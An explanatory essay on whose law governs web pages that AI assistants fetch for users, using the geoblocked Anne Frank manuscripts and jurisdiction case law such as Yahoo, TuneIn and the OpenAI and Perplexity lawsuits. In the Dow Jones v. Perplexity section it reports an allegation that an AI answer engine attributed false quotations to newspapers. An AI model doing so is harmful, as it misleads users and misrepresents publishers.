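# Whose law governs content an AI system retrieves on behalf of a user?

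## What happens when an assistant fetches a page

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions partly from what they learned in training and partly from text they retrieve from the web while the user waits. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, usually retrieves this text using its own servers, which may be in a different country from the user. A book may be out of copyright in one country but not in another, and countries also differ on whether people may publish insults to a head of state or old newspaper reports of a private person's bankruptcy. An assistant can therefore summarize a page that is illegal in the user's country, or that the website blocks for visitors from there. Courts and scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about which country's law applies to a web page, and the assistant adds a third party, with its own location, between the page and its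 reader.

A dispute over Anne Frank's diary is a useful test case because the copyright position is clear on each side of the Dutch-Belgian border. The facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). The Anne Frank Fonds, which her father established in 1963, holds the copyright in her writings. Parts of them remain under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, but the copyright has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In September 2021 the Anne Frank Stichting, a separate foundation that maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, and two scholarly bodies put a Dutch-language edition of the manuscripts online for free. They blocked visitors from countries where the copyright still applies. The Fonds sued anyway, and in July 2026 the Court accepted that such a block can be sufficient even if a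 user with the right software can get round it.

A user in the Netherlands asks an assistant to summarize the manuscripts site. The assistant's provider, which has an American parent company, sends the request from a server in Belgium. The site would have refused a request from the user's own browser, but it accepts the one from the Belgian server, and a few seconds later the user is reading a summary.

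### One request, step by step

The user's question first goes to the provider, over a connection that carries the user's IP address, the number other machines on the internet use to send replies back. The language model, the program that generates the assistant's text, then produces either an answer or a request to search. *Web search*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, lists three actions the company's reasoning models can take at this point: running a search, opening a page and looking for something within a page. The model can repeat these actions, refining its searches as it reads.

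The search query rarely matches what the user typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, run a narrower search for one drug and a conference. In the Anne Frank case, the model might search in Dutch for the title of the scholarly edition and pick the manuscripts site from the results. If the user pastes in the address, there is no search. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can, for security reasons, open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's message or in earlier search results. Either the user or the model may therefore choose the page, which matters when deciding who fetched it.

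The provider's server then connects to the source site, the website the content comes from, and requests the page. The site checks where the request seems to come from. If it refuses, Anthropic's tool returns the error code "url_not_accessible", and the model has to answer without the page. If it accepts, the provider's server receives the text and adds it to the model's input along with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding documents relevant to a query and giving their text to the model before it answers. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and a research paper about 125,000. Newer versions of the tool let the model write code that removes irrelevant parts before the text enters its input.

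The model then writes its answer, usually with links. OpenAI says a model often consults more pages than it cites, so a page can shape an answer without being cited. The Dutch user has never connected to the manuscripts site. Some of the site's text went to a server in Belgium and then into the model's input, and the model's paraphrase of it appeared on a screen in the Netherlands.

### How a site guesses where its visitor is

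A website has to infer a visitor's country from an IP address. Registries assign blocks of addresses to internet companies and other large networks, and commercial databases match those blocks to places, fairly reliably for countries and less so for cities. A geoblock refuses access based on the visitor's apparent location. Usually, the site's software looks up the address in one of these databases and refuses access if the country is on a list. Phones can also report GPS coordinates, paying customers have billing addresses, and the delay on a connection gives a rough idea of distance. But for an anonymous reader of a free page, the IP address is almost the only evidence of location.

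Barnes, in *IP Geolocation is Critical for Compliance*, explains why complying with so many laws depends on guessing a visitor's location from their IP address. Legislatures and courts increasingly tell websites and other internet services to change what they do for people in one territory. Operators want to limit those changes to that territory, so they need to know who is there, and for a visitor without an account they have little to go on besides the address. The social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi when the state required age checks. OpenDNS, a service that translates website names into addresses, left France after a court there ordered large services of its type to block certain sports streaming sites. In cases like these, a wrong guess can change whether someone can use the service at all.

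People have long known how to use a VPN to make websites infer the wrong location for them. A VPN routes a user's traffic through another computer, so websites receive that computer's address and infer that the user is there. An assistant that fetches pages from its provider's server has the same effect on the source site, though the user may have wanted only a summary.

When an assistant fetches a page, the request involves two separate connections. The first runs from the user to the provider and carries the user's address. The second runs from the provider's server to the source site and carries the server's address, because the site has to send the page back to the machine that requested it. The server does not ordinarily pass the user's address to the site. A provider could include the user's country in its request, but the site would need software to read that information and a reason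 to trust it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention doing this in their documentation for site owners about their fetchers.

The outcome therefore depends on where the provider put its server. If the server were in Rotterdam instead of Antwerp, the Dutch user would get an error instead of a summary. A Belgian user whose request went through Rotterdam would also get the error, although Belgian law lets anyone read the diary's text. In both cases the geoblock works as designed, but it checks the location of the server rather than the user.

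### Four ways to get the same page

Not all assistants work like the one in the example. Four designs are in use, and they differ in what the source site's operator can see and when the operator can refuse access.

| Design | Address the source site sees | When the site can refuse | Copy that the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fetch from the provider's server | The provider's | At the moment of the question | A fresh copy on the provider's server |
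| Index or cache | The crawler's, at some earlier date | Only when the crawler called | The provider's stored copy |
| Third-party search company | The search company's, at some earlier date | Only when that company's crawler called | Text from the search company's index |
| Browser agent on the user's device | The user's own | At the moment of the question | The page as the user's device received it |

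The live fetch is the simplest case to analyze because it happens at a definite time and from a definite place, and the site had a chance to refuse it. Each provider gives its fetcher a name and includes it in the request. OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User for pages that ChatGPT visits in response to a user's question, and Anthropic uses Claude-User. Some providers also run web browsers on their own machines, in which the assistant clicks and scrolls as a person would. Google uses the name Google-Agent for this traffic, and Anthropic's counterpart is Claude-Agent. This browsing also belongs with the live fetch because the requests still come from an address at the provider.

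With an index or cache, the assistant reads a stored copy of the page, collected earlier by the provider's crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) or through a previous request. The user's request never reaches the source site. The site could check location only when the copy was made, and only against the address of the machine that made it. The stored copy may also be out of date. If the Stichting had put up its geoblock a month after a crawler copied the page, the assistant could have kept using that copy to answer Dutch users until the provider refreshed it. For copyright purposes, storing the copy is a separate act from reading it.

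AWS's *Web Search*, the guide to a search tool from Amazon's cloud computing division, describes the purest case of retrieval from stored copies. The tool takes pages only from an index and cache inside AWS and does not currently fetch them from the live web. It runs in three US regions (Virginia, Ohio and Oregon), and queries, stored pages and results do not cross from one region to another. A Dutch user of an application that relies on this tool would therefore get text from a copy in the United States. The Belgian server central to the running example would play no part in answering the request.

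Many providers mix the two designs. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that looks for the page in an internal index first and fetches it live only if the index lacks it. Anthropic's fetch tool also caches what it retrieves, and later versions have a setting that bypasses the cache. OpenAI lets developers switch off live access and use only stored results. Two users who ask for the same page an hour apart may therefore set off legally different events and be unable to tell from the answers.

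The third-party design involves another company, and perhaps another country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT may send search queries to Microsoft's Bing on OpenAI's behalf, without the user's IP address or account details but possibly with an approximate location. Microsoft can therefore tell that a query comes from someone in the Netherlands, but not who sent it. That is enough for a search company to leave a page out of its Dutch results, and the assistant may then never find it. Under this design, the company that holds the stored copy and the company that writes the answer are also different defendants. Microsoft's *Web search*, a guide for its cloud customers, warns that their data leaves their compliance and geographic boundary when a model uses Bing in this way. Often the search company supplies only an address and a few lines of text, and the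 AI provider's server then opens the page itself.

A browser agent on the user's own device would produce the opposite result in this example. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with a built-in assistant, and other products add an assistant to the user's existing browser. CHEQ's *The Cyborg Session*, a security vendor's analysis of Claude's browser extension, notes that such agents use the user's real IP address, cookies and logged-in sessions. The request would therefore come from a Dutch IP address, and the manuscripts site's geoblock would refuse it, as intended.

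When an assistant works through the user's own browser, the fetch is local, but other complications arise. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) notes that these agents can reach the passwords, email and bank accounts stored in the browser, so they can open pages that no outside server could. Sites also can't easily tell that an assistant is at work. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested ways to detect seven AI browsing agents, which use real browsers and do the sort of tasks people do. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet security company, caught one of the seven, while the paper's own method caught all seven by looking at how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Until sites adopt something like that method, they would have difficulty complying with a law that required them to treat assistants differently from people. And unless the model runs on the device, the text of the page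 still has to travel to the provider's servers, so it may be processed abroad.

### What providers disclose, and what they leave out

The providers' documentation can help site owners identify who is requesting a page. OpenAI publishes a list of IP addresses for each of its fetchers, Google does so for its main groups of fetchers, and Anthropic has a list for its crawlers. A site can use these lists to confirm, for example, that a request identified as ChatGPT-User comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, according to the *Changelog* for its crawling documentation, Google also began explaining how sites can authenticate some of its requests with an experimental method called Web Bot Auth.

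All of this identifies the fetcher but not the user's country. Suppose the Stichting wanted to keep Dutch readers from reaching the manuscripts through ChatGPT. With only the published lists to go on, it would have to either block ChatGPT-User entirely, which would also shut out Belgian readers, or admit it for everyone, including Dutch readers.

The older tool for steering automated visitors is robots.txt, a file in which a site states which robots may visit which pages. It is also all-or-nothing, and providers disagree about whether it applies to visits a user starts. OpenAI writes that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts each visit. The trade publication PPC Land, in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, traced this position to an edit of December 9, 2025, which removed language indicating that the fetcher would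 comply. Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, for much the same reason. Anthropic honors it for Claude-User as well as for its crawlers, and adds that its robots will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep robots out. OpenAI and Google thus rest their practice on the premise that the visit is the user's own, which a court may or may not accept.

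Both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers enter a user's approximate location, by country, region, city or time zone. ChatGPT also estimates the user's location from the IP address, though OpenAI acknowledges that a VPN can make the estimate wrong. This information is meant to improve search results, for example by finding restaurants in the right city. Anthropic's *Web search tool* presents the setting as a way to localize results, and neither company states that it changes where a fetch is sent from. A developer could enter "NL" for the Dutch user and the request could still leave from Belgium. This is awkward for providers, because they often know roughly where the reader is when the source site cannot, and may already use that knowledge to choose search results.

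The most important omission, for legal purposes, is the country of the server. AWS names its regions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say in these guides which country a user-triggered fetch will come from, or whether the next one will come from the same country. Outsiders can look up the published addresses in a geolocation database, though such databases contain errors. Dark Visitors' *Claude-SearchBot*, an entry in a directory of web robots, reports that this crawler normally visits from the United States. However, the crawler builds Anthropic's search index, so its location is weak evidence of where Claude-User fetches from. It can even be hard for outsiders to establish whether a page was fetched live or taken from a stored copy. Google says its tool falls back to a live fetch, but also lists as a limitation that the tool does not fetch live versions of web pages. A court would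 need the provider's logs to find out what happened in a particular case, and if a legal rule depended on the server's location, users and publishers could not tell in advance which law applied to them.

### Several questions in one

Lawyers break the question of whose law governs into parts, starting with three different powers of a state, all called jurisdiction.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for conduct. The Netherlands exercises it by protecting parts of Anne Frank's writings until 2037, but it is hard to say whether that protection extends to a request sent from Belgium or an answer composed there. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to have a state's courts hear a dispute, such as a claim by the Fonds in Amsterdam against an American company. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, and it is confined to a state's own territory much more strictly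 than the other two. Dutch officials can seize a bank account in Amsterdam, but they cannot shut down a server in Belgium. A Dutch court might be entitled to hear the case and give judgment against a company with nothing in the Netherlands to seize, and the Fonds would then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

Courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs a dispute with links to several countries. A court that hears a case does not automatically apply its own law. For example, a Dutch judge hearing a complaint about copying on the Belgian server might have to decide it under Belgian copyright law. Courts apply foreign law mainly in private disputes, such as those over copyright, defamation or contracts. Criminal courts and regulators generally enforce only their own state's law, so they cannot apply a foreign statute instead if that law does not cover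 the conduct.

The governing law may also differ from one act to the next. In the example, the provider requested a page, received a copy, fed it to a model and delivered a summary, all within a few seconds. A court could place the request in Belgium and the delivery in the Netherlands, so different laws could govern the two acts. Two states could also both claim the same act.

Four links connect the example to particular countries:

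- The user is in the Netherlands, the restricting country (the country whose law forbids or limits the content), and reads the summary there.
- The server is in Belgium, where it requests and receives a text that is in the public domain.
- The source site has a Dutch publisher in the Stichting, which closed it to Dutch visitors. The machines that host the site could stand in yet another country, and the example leaves that open.
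- The provider answers to an American parent. Large American providers often contract with European users through an Irish subsidiary, which would add one more country.

Two of these links lead to the Netherlands, because somebody reads the text there and because a publisher based there has tried to prevent that. Some links are also easier to change than others. A user or a parent company is unlikely to relocate because of a web page, but the provider can move a fetch from Belgium to another country by changing its network configuration, and neither the user nor the Stichting would have any reason to notice.

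## When a state's courts and laws reach online content

Courts have mostly used three tests to decide whether online content is connected closely enough to their country. The accessibility test requires only that people in the country can open the content. The targeting test requires that somebody directed the content, or the service that carries it, at people there. The effects test allows a state to act on conduct abroad that has substantial and foreseeable consequences inside its borders. The tests overlap in practice. American courts, for instance, usually require proof that the defendant aimed at the place where the harm occurred, which makes their effects test similar to the targeting test.

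A court can use any of these tests to decide whether it may hear a case or whether its country's statute covers what the defendant did, and the two answers can differ. A Dutch court could accept a claim from the Anne Frank Fonds because people in Amsterdam can open the web page, then dismiss it because the publisher never directed the page at the Netherlands. Press reports that a court "has jurisdiction" over an AI company often leave out which question the judge answered.

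### Yahoo and the French orders

In 2000, users were auctioning about a thousand Nazi objects on Yahoo's American website. French criminal law forbids the public display of such objects. Anyone in France could open yahoo.com and bid, although Yahoo's French site did not host the auctions. Two French organizations, the anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued Yahoo in Paris.

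Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ruled on May 22, 2000 that Yahoo had committed a wrong in France by letting people there view the objects and take part in the sale. He accepted that the wrong was unintentional. He based his ruling on both accessibility, because French users could see the auctions, and effects, because the two organizations suffered harm in France. He ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the auctions.

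Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible, because it could not tell which of its visitors were French. Gomez put the question to three experts: Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, the British security engineer Ben Laurie and the French engineer François Wallon. They estimated that Yahoo could correctly identify about 70% of users in France by their IP addresses. Many of the rest would be missed because of how large networks assigned addresses. AOL's French subscribers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. Laurie and Wallon thought Yahoo could get close to 90% by also asking visitors with ambiguous addresses where they were. Cerf objected that people could lie, and that many would find the question intrusive.

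On November 20, 2000, Gomez confirmed the order and gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. He pointed out that Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors who connected from France. Yahoo could therefore hardly claim to have no idea which visitors were French. The same argument could apply to an AI provider that estimates a user's location to improve search results.

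Yahoo changed its auction rules in January 2001 to exclude Nazi items, and said it had done so for its own reasons. It had also asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. Judge Jeremy Fogel granted the request in November 2001, ruling that enforcing the orders would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The two French organizations appealed, arguing that a California court had no power over them.

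The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ended the case in January 2006 with a split decision by eleven judges. Eight held that the California court had jurisdiction over the French organizations because they had sent Yahoo a demand letter in California and obtained orders requiring it to change its conduct there. But three of those eight thought the dispute was not ready for decision, since nobody had tried to enforce the orders or collect the fines. Together with the three judges who found no jurisdiction, they formed a majority for dismissal, so the appeals court never decided whether the First Amendment barred enforcement.

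In the Yahoo case, a French court heard the dispute and applied French law, but it could collect only if Yahoo had assets in France or an American court helped. The case therefore doesn't prove that any country can regulate any website its residents can open, although it is often cited for that. Geolocation has improved since then, so an assistant's provider would struggle to argue, as Yahoo did, that it can't tell where its users are. The sites an assistant retrieves from still have that problem, because they see the location of the assistant's server instead of the user's, much as an AOL subscriber in Lyon appeared to Yahoo to be in Virginia.

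### Targeting in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its best-known list of targeting factors in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), which joined two Austrian cases about holidays. Peter Pammer had booked a freighter voyage with a German company and wanted a refund because the ship did not match its description. The Hotel Alpenhof was suing a German guest who had left without paying the bill. If a trader "directs" its activities to a consumer's country, EU law lets the consumer sue either there or in the trader's country, while the trader can generally sue only in the consumer's country. The Court had to decide when a trader's website shows that it is directing its activities to another country.

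It held that being able to open the site is not enough. Neither is an email address, or a language and currency that the trader would use at home anyway. A court should look for signs that the trader meant to do business with consumers in the other country:

- a language or currency other than the trader's own, with the option to book in it
- telephone numbers with an international code
- paid search listings aimed at consumers abroad
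- a domain ending other than that of the trader's country
- travel directions from other countries, or a mention of foreign customers

The list is not exhaustive, and a court weighs the signs together. EU choice-of-law rules for consumer contracts also use the word "directs", so the same evidence can help decide both which court hears a consumer's case and which country's consumer protections apply.

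In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court used targeting to decide whether EU trademark law applied at all. L'Oréal objected to perfumes and cosmetics that sellers offered on eBay without its consent, some of them from outside Europe. The Court held that EU trademark rights cover an offer only if it targets consumers in the protected territory, and that the places a seller will ship to are particularly important evidence of this. It added that a seller cannot avoid those rights merely because its server is outside the EU. The disputed offers appeared on ebay.co.uk, which the Court was prepared to assume targeted British consumers unless shown evidence to the contrary.

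*Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012) involved something closer to what an assistant does. Football Dataco, which handled data rights for the English and Scottish leagues, accused Sportradar of copying its live match statistics. Sportradar kept its data on servers in Germany and Austria. When someone in Britain clicked on a live score at a betting site, Sportradar's server sent the figures to their computer. Sportradar argued that any infringement took place only where its servers were.

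The Court disagreed, holding that the sending also took place in the user's country if Sportradar had intended to target people there. Evidence of that intention could include the subject of the data (British football), the use of English, and contracts with bookmakers that served British customers. The Court refused to look only at the server's location because it can be hard to establish where a server is, and because a company could escape a country's law by moving the server while continuing to serve the same public. Both reasons apply equally to the servers that fetch pages for an assistant.

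The Court has, however, treated a website's accessibility in a country as enough for that country's courts to hear a copyright case. Peter Pinckney, a musician living in Toulouse, discovered that an Austrian company had pressed his songs onto CDs, which British companies were selling online. The Court held in *Pinckney* (2013) that a French court could hear his claim against the Austrian company because people in France could buy the CDs from a website accessible there. In *Hejduk* (2015), an Austrian photographer sued a German company that had put her pictures of buildings on its website without permission. The company objected that its .de site was not directed at Austria, but the Court held that this did not affect jurisdiction.

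Under these rulings, a court that takes a case on this basis can award damages only for harm in its own country, so the photographer could recover in Vienna only for harm in Austria. The claimant must also show that the defendant infringed copyright under that country's law. The Court applies different rules to reputational harm, following *eDate* (2011). In *Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue at home over an American web article.

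English courts have explicitly applied targeting to copyright. TuneIn, an American company, offered listeners a directory of online radio stations worldwide. Warner and Sony sued it in London over stations that had no license to play their music to British listeners. The High Court ruled largely in their favor in 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld most of that ruling in 2021. The trial judge, quoted in Smith (2026), *Copyright, Targeting and Geo-Blocking*, considered targeting first because British copyright does not apply without it. The Court of Appeal agreed that being accessible from Britain was not enough to establish targeting, relying on *L'Oréal* and *Football Dataco*.

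Many of the stations had never sought British listeners. A station licensed in its own country and broadcasting to it might have broken no British law. TuneIn, however, ran a service for people in Britain, and the courts judged its conduct separately from the stations'. An intermediary can therefore bring content within the reach of a country's law even when the original publisher did not.

It is now less clear whether the EU still applies the targeting test to copyright. In the Anne Frank case, the Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether putting a work online communicates it to the public of a country only if the publication is directed at that public. Smith points out that the Court did not answer directly and that its judgment mentions none of the targeting cases on which the English court had relied. Instead, the Court made publishers responsible for blocking access from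 countries where they know a work is still protected. Smith thinks this either rejects the targeting test or inverts it, and that British and EU law have separated on the point. That seems a correct reading of the Court's reasoning, but the case concerned a publisher's freely accessible website, and the Court did not need to consider a service that selects and rewrites other people's pages.

### The American route

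American courts look first at the defendant's contacts with the state where the case is brought. A court can hear a claim against an outsider only if those contacts are sufficient and the claim relates to them. The rule mostly settles disputes between American states, but courts also apply it to foreign companies.

*Calder v. Jones* (1984) is the main authority on jurisdiction based on effects within a state. The *National Enquirer*, written and edited in Florida, published an article about the actress Shirley Jones, who lived and worked in California. She sued in California, where the paper sold about 600,000 copies a week. The Supreme Court allowed the case against the writer and the editor because they had aimed the story at California, knowing that she would suffer most of the harm there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court stressed that the defendant must have created a connection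 with the state beyond injuring someone who lives there.

When websites arrived, many courts adopted a shortcut for deciding jurisdiction from *Zippo* (1997), in which the lighter manufacturer sued an online news service that had taken the same name. The Pennsylvania trial court placed websites on a sliding scale. Passive sites, which only displayed information, could not support jurisdiction, but sites that did business with local customers could. For sites in between, the court looked at how interactive and commercial the site was. The news service had to defend itself in Pennsylvania because it had about 3,000 paying subscribers there.

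The scale is much less useful now that nearly every site is interactive. Judge Failla (2025) still mentioned it in *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* as an aid in deciding whether a company does business in New York. But she accepted that interactivity alone is not enough, and asked instead whether the company had targeted New York residents and whether they used its services.

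*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) then broadened what counts as targeting in the western states. Brandon Briskin bought clothes from an online shop on his phone in California. Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the payment, allegedly put tracking software on his phone and used the data to profile him without his consent. An earlier panel had dismissed the case because Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed, ten votes to one. It held that Shopify had aimed its conduct at California by knowingly installing software on a device it could tell was there, and that Briskin did not have to show that Shopify favored California over other states.

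The dissent's concern in *Briskin* was that a company could now be sued wherever a customer carried a phone. That is a fair description of the result for a business that learns its customers' locations and deals with them individually. This is not obviously unfair, since the company chose to collect the information. But *Briskin* concerned a direct intrusion on the claimant's own phone, so a publisher complaining that an assistant used its article would have to argue by analogy. The ruling also does not decide which country's copyright law applies.

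### AI providers who say it happened elsewhere

When publishers sue them abroad, companies that train models in the United States can argue that they copied nothing in the publisher's country. Courts in Ontario and Delhi have considered this argument, and a New York court has considered the domestic version. All three courts allowed the case against the AI company to go ahead.

#### Ontario

A group of Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. OpenAI's main objections were that it was not located in the province, did no business there, and had done its crawling and training elsewhere, according to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*.

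In November 2025, Justice Kimmel rejected the jurisdictional objections of six OpenAI companies and dismissed the claims against four others. The Canadian copyright lawyer Sookman (2025) describes three links to Ontario that the judge relied on: OpenAI carried on business there, had arguably infringed copyright there, and had made relevant contracts there. The evidence that it carried on business in Ontario was entirely virtual and consisted of a crawler that collected material from Canadian websites, services offered to users in Ontario, advertising, trademarks and contracts. On infringement, the judge drew on *SOCAN*, a Supreme Court of Canada ruling on online music under which Canadian copyright law can reach a transmission that begins or ends in Canada. The relevant links to Canada include the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user, and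 their weight varies with the dispute.

Sookman criticizes the ruling on two grounds. First, later Supreme Court decisions suggest that carrying on business requires some physical presence. Second, *SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work, whereas for reproduction claims Canada's federal courts have looked only at where the copy was made. The second criticism matters for assistants because one request can involve both reproduction and communication. In the running example, the Belgian server makes a copy and the provider then transmits a summary to the Netherlands. A Canadian court that followed the federal cases could place the copying in Belgium alone and the communication in both Belgium and the Netherlands.

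The ruling decided only that the Ontario court could hear the dispute. Kimmel left OpenAI free to argue later that Canada's Copyright Act does not cover what it did. The Ontario Court of Appeal has since dismissed OpenAI's appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), so the suit is proceeding in Ontario.

Eleven days after that news, Canada's Federal Court reached the opposite result in a similar case. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit because Llama was trained in the US* (2026) reports that on November 24 the court struck out a class action by four authors because Meta had done the copying and training for its Llama models in the United States. Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The result fits the federal courts' approach to reproduction and shows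 the limits of what the Ontario publishers have won so far. A court can hear their case, but the statute may not cover the training they complain of. Their claims about what ChatGPT delivers to people in Canada look safer, because they have a connection to Canada that the training claims may lack.

#### Delhi

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have infringed copyright in India because it stored its data and trained its models elsewhere.

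Justice Amit Bansal disagreed on July 24, 2026, in a provisional ruling on ANI's request for an injunction. The connections with India were stronger than in many such cases. According to CMS (2026), an international law firm, the judge noted that ANI had its main office in Delhi, that OpenAI offered its service specifically to users across India, and that ANI had pleaded that ChatGPT generated the disputed responses in India from ANI's prompts. The computers that produced those responses may not have been in India, but the judge seems to have been willing to treat a response as generated where the user asked for it, at least to let the case continue.

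The training claim was harder, because OpenAI had stored ANI's articles on American servers. *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, by the Indian law firm Intepat, says the judge treated this storage as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India and sent them abroad. The judge reasoned that Indian copyright law did not require the court to examine the last step by itself, because otherwise infringers could avoid the law by moving one step offshore. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the judge also called for a flexible view of territory in light of cloud computing.

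OpenAI is challenging this part of the ruling, although it won on the injunction because the judge held that an exception for private use and research provisionally covered the training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI training* (2026), OpenAI argues that merely accessing an article does not breach copyright, so access from India cannot bring training abroad under Indian law. This is a serious point, because if opening a page infringes nothing, it is odd for the place where it was opened to determine which law governs a later infringement. ANI replies that the training began with taking content from its website in India. But OpenAI's argument is much weaker for the assistant's answers, because the company sends those to users in India whatever happened during training.

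ANI has also appealed. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that two judges asked OpenAI to respond and listed ANI's appeal for December 5, 2026, the same day the court was due to hear OpenAI's challenge. Bansal's findings on territory remain provisional until the appeals court rules.

As Intepat notes, the case has also left open whether RAG answers infringe as a category, because ANI had not pleaded that they do. The judge thought the responses ANI complained of probably came from RAG rather than from memorized training data, and found them too different from ANI's articles to infringe.

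#### New York

In *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* object to Perplexity copying their articles into an index for its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system and giving users answers that reproduce or closely summarize them. They also complain that Perplexity attributes false quotations to their papers. Perplexity has its headquarters in San Francisco and told the court that its servers and data were in Northern Virginia.

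Failla refused in August 2025 to dismiss the case or transfer it to California. Perplexity had registered to do business in New York, rented an office there and employed its chief strategy officer in the state. It also had a web page inviting people to discover New York with its product, and gave free subscriptions to students who promoted it on local campuses. The company argued that none of these contacts, taken individually, had enough to do with the alleged infringement, but Failla considered them together. New York law requires a claim to have some real relationship to the defendant's local business, and the copied articles in the index made it possible to sell the answers.

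Perplexity also objected that nobody had shown that any New York user had received the publishers' content. Some judges in the same court have dismissed cases because no local sale was proven. Failla thought Perplexity's efforts to win New York users were enough at this stage, when the court takes a claimant's allegations as true. Failla also considered New York's rule for harmful acts committed outside the state, and found that lost revenue in the New York market counted as injury there. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) adds that the fairness factors, including the burden on Perplexity and New York's interest in the dispute, on balance favored the publishers.

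The ruling let the claims proceed in New York without deciding whether Perplexity had infringed any copyrights. It is also of limited use in cross-border cases, because federal copyright law is the same in New York, Virginia and California, so the server's location could affect only where the parties litigated. If Perplexity's servers had been in Belgium, the publishers would also have had to show that American copyright law covered the copying done there.

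### The site avoids Dutch readers, but the assistant does not

In the running example, each of the three tests gives a different result for the source site than for the assistant. Suppose the provider offers the assistant in Dutch, charges Dutch subscribers in euros and uses their approximate location to choose search results.

| Test | The manuscripts site | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Refuses ordinary Dutch connections, though some readers get in with a VPN | Anyone in the Netherlands can use it |
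| Targeting | The geoblock points away from Dutch readers | Language, prices and localized results point toward them |
| Effects | Few Dutch readers reach the text directly | Dutch readers may receive protected material through answers |

The site's language is weaker evidence than it may appear, since Dutch is also the language of most Belgians. With the geoblock in place, the Stichting has a good case that it did not direct anything at the Netherlands. The provider cannot simply rely on the same argument, because in *TuneIn*, the nearest authority, the courts held the American directory responsible for serving British listeners, regardless of what the foreign stations had intended.

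A Dutch court could probably hear a claim by the Fonds against the provider. If the defendant were an Irish subsidiary, *Hejduk* would require little more than that the disputed material be accessible in the Netherlands. The EU rules behind *Hejduk* do not generally cover an American parent, but Dutch procedural law has a similar rule for harm that occurs in the country. The Fonds would still need Dutch copyright law to apply to the answer, which depends partly on the nature of the service.

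Providers can reasonably argue that offering a general service in a country does not amount to targeting that country with every answer. The assistant answers questions on many subjects, from recipes to Anne Frank, and nobody at the company decided to send a particular text to a particular country. In *Football Dataco*, the court looked for an intention to target the public with the data in dispute, and the evidence included data about British football supplied for British bettors. A provider with one worldwide product could say that it has shown no comparable interest in bringing Anne Frank's manuscripts to the Netherlands. It might add that otherwise every answer would be subject to the law of every country where the product is sold.

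That last objection is weaker for an assistant than for a website. A web page is available worldwide, so a pure accessibility test exposes its publisher to nearly two hundred legal systems. An assistant writes each answer for one person, who is usually in one place. Treating the answer as directed at that place would add one country's law. A worldwide provider would still need to know many countries' rules, but would not have to apply them all to each answer.

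The courts in these cases also tended to judge the service as a whole. The Court of Justice was willing to treat listings on ebay.co.uk as aimed at British consumers because of the site they appeared on. In *Briskin*, the court dropped any requirement that a company give one state special attention, and the Delhi judge relied on the fact that OpenAI offered its service to Indian users. None of these rulings settles the question for copyright in retrieved answers. Still, a provider that seeks Dutch customers, knows roughly where they are and sends them individual replies has probably targeted the Netherlands with those replies, even if no employee thought about their content. A company whose English-language service is open to the world but has no Dutch marketing or prices would have a better defense.

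The position is different when the provider has good reason to believe that the user is elsewhere. If a subscriber with a Belgian billing address connects from Amsterdam through a VPN in Brussels, everything the provider knows suggests that the user is in Belgium. The answer is then hard to describe as directed at the Netherlands, although Dutch law might still apply under an accessibility or effects test. Because targeting depends on what a company intended or could tell, location data that providers collect for other reasons will become evidence in these cases.

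Even a clear finding that the provider targeted the Netherlands would support applying Dutch law only to the delivery of the summary. A court that treats copying as happening where the machine is, as Canada's federal courts do, could still apply Belgian law to the copy on the Belgian server.

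## What a geoblock changes in law

A geoblock has legal consequences under EU copyright law even though readers can get past it with a VPN. A publisher that blocks a country excludes people there from the public it is addressing, including those who get around the block. A Dutch reader with a VPN can therefore view Anne Frank's manuscripts even though the Stichting has not, in law, offered them to the Dutch public.

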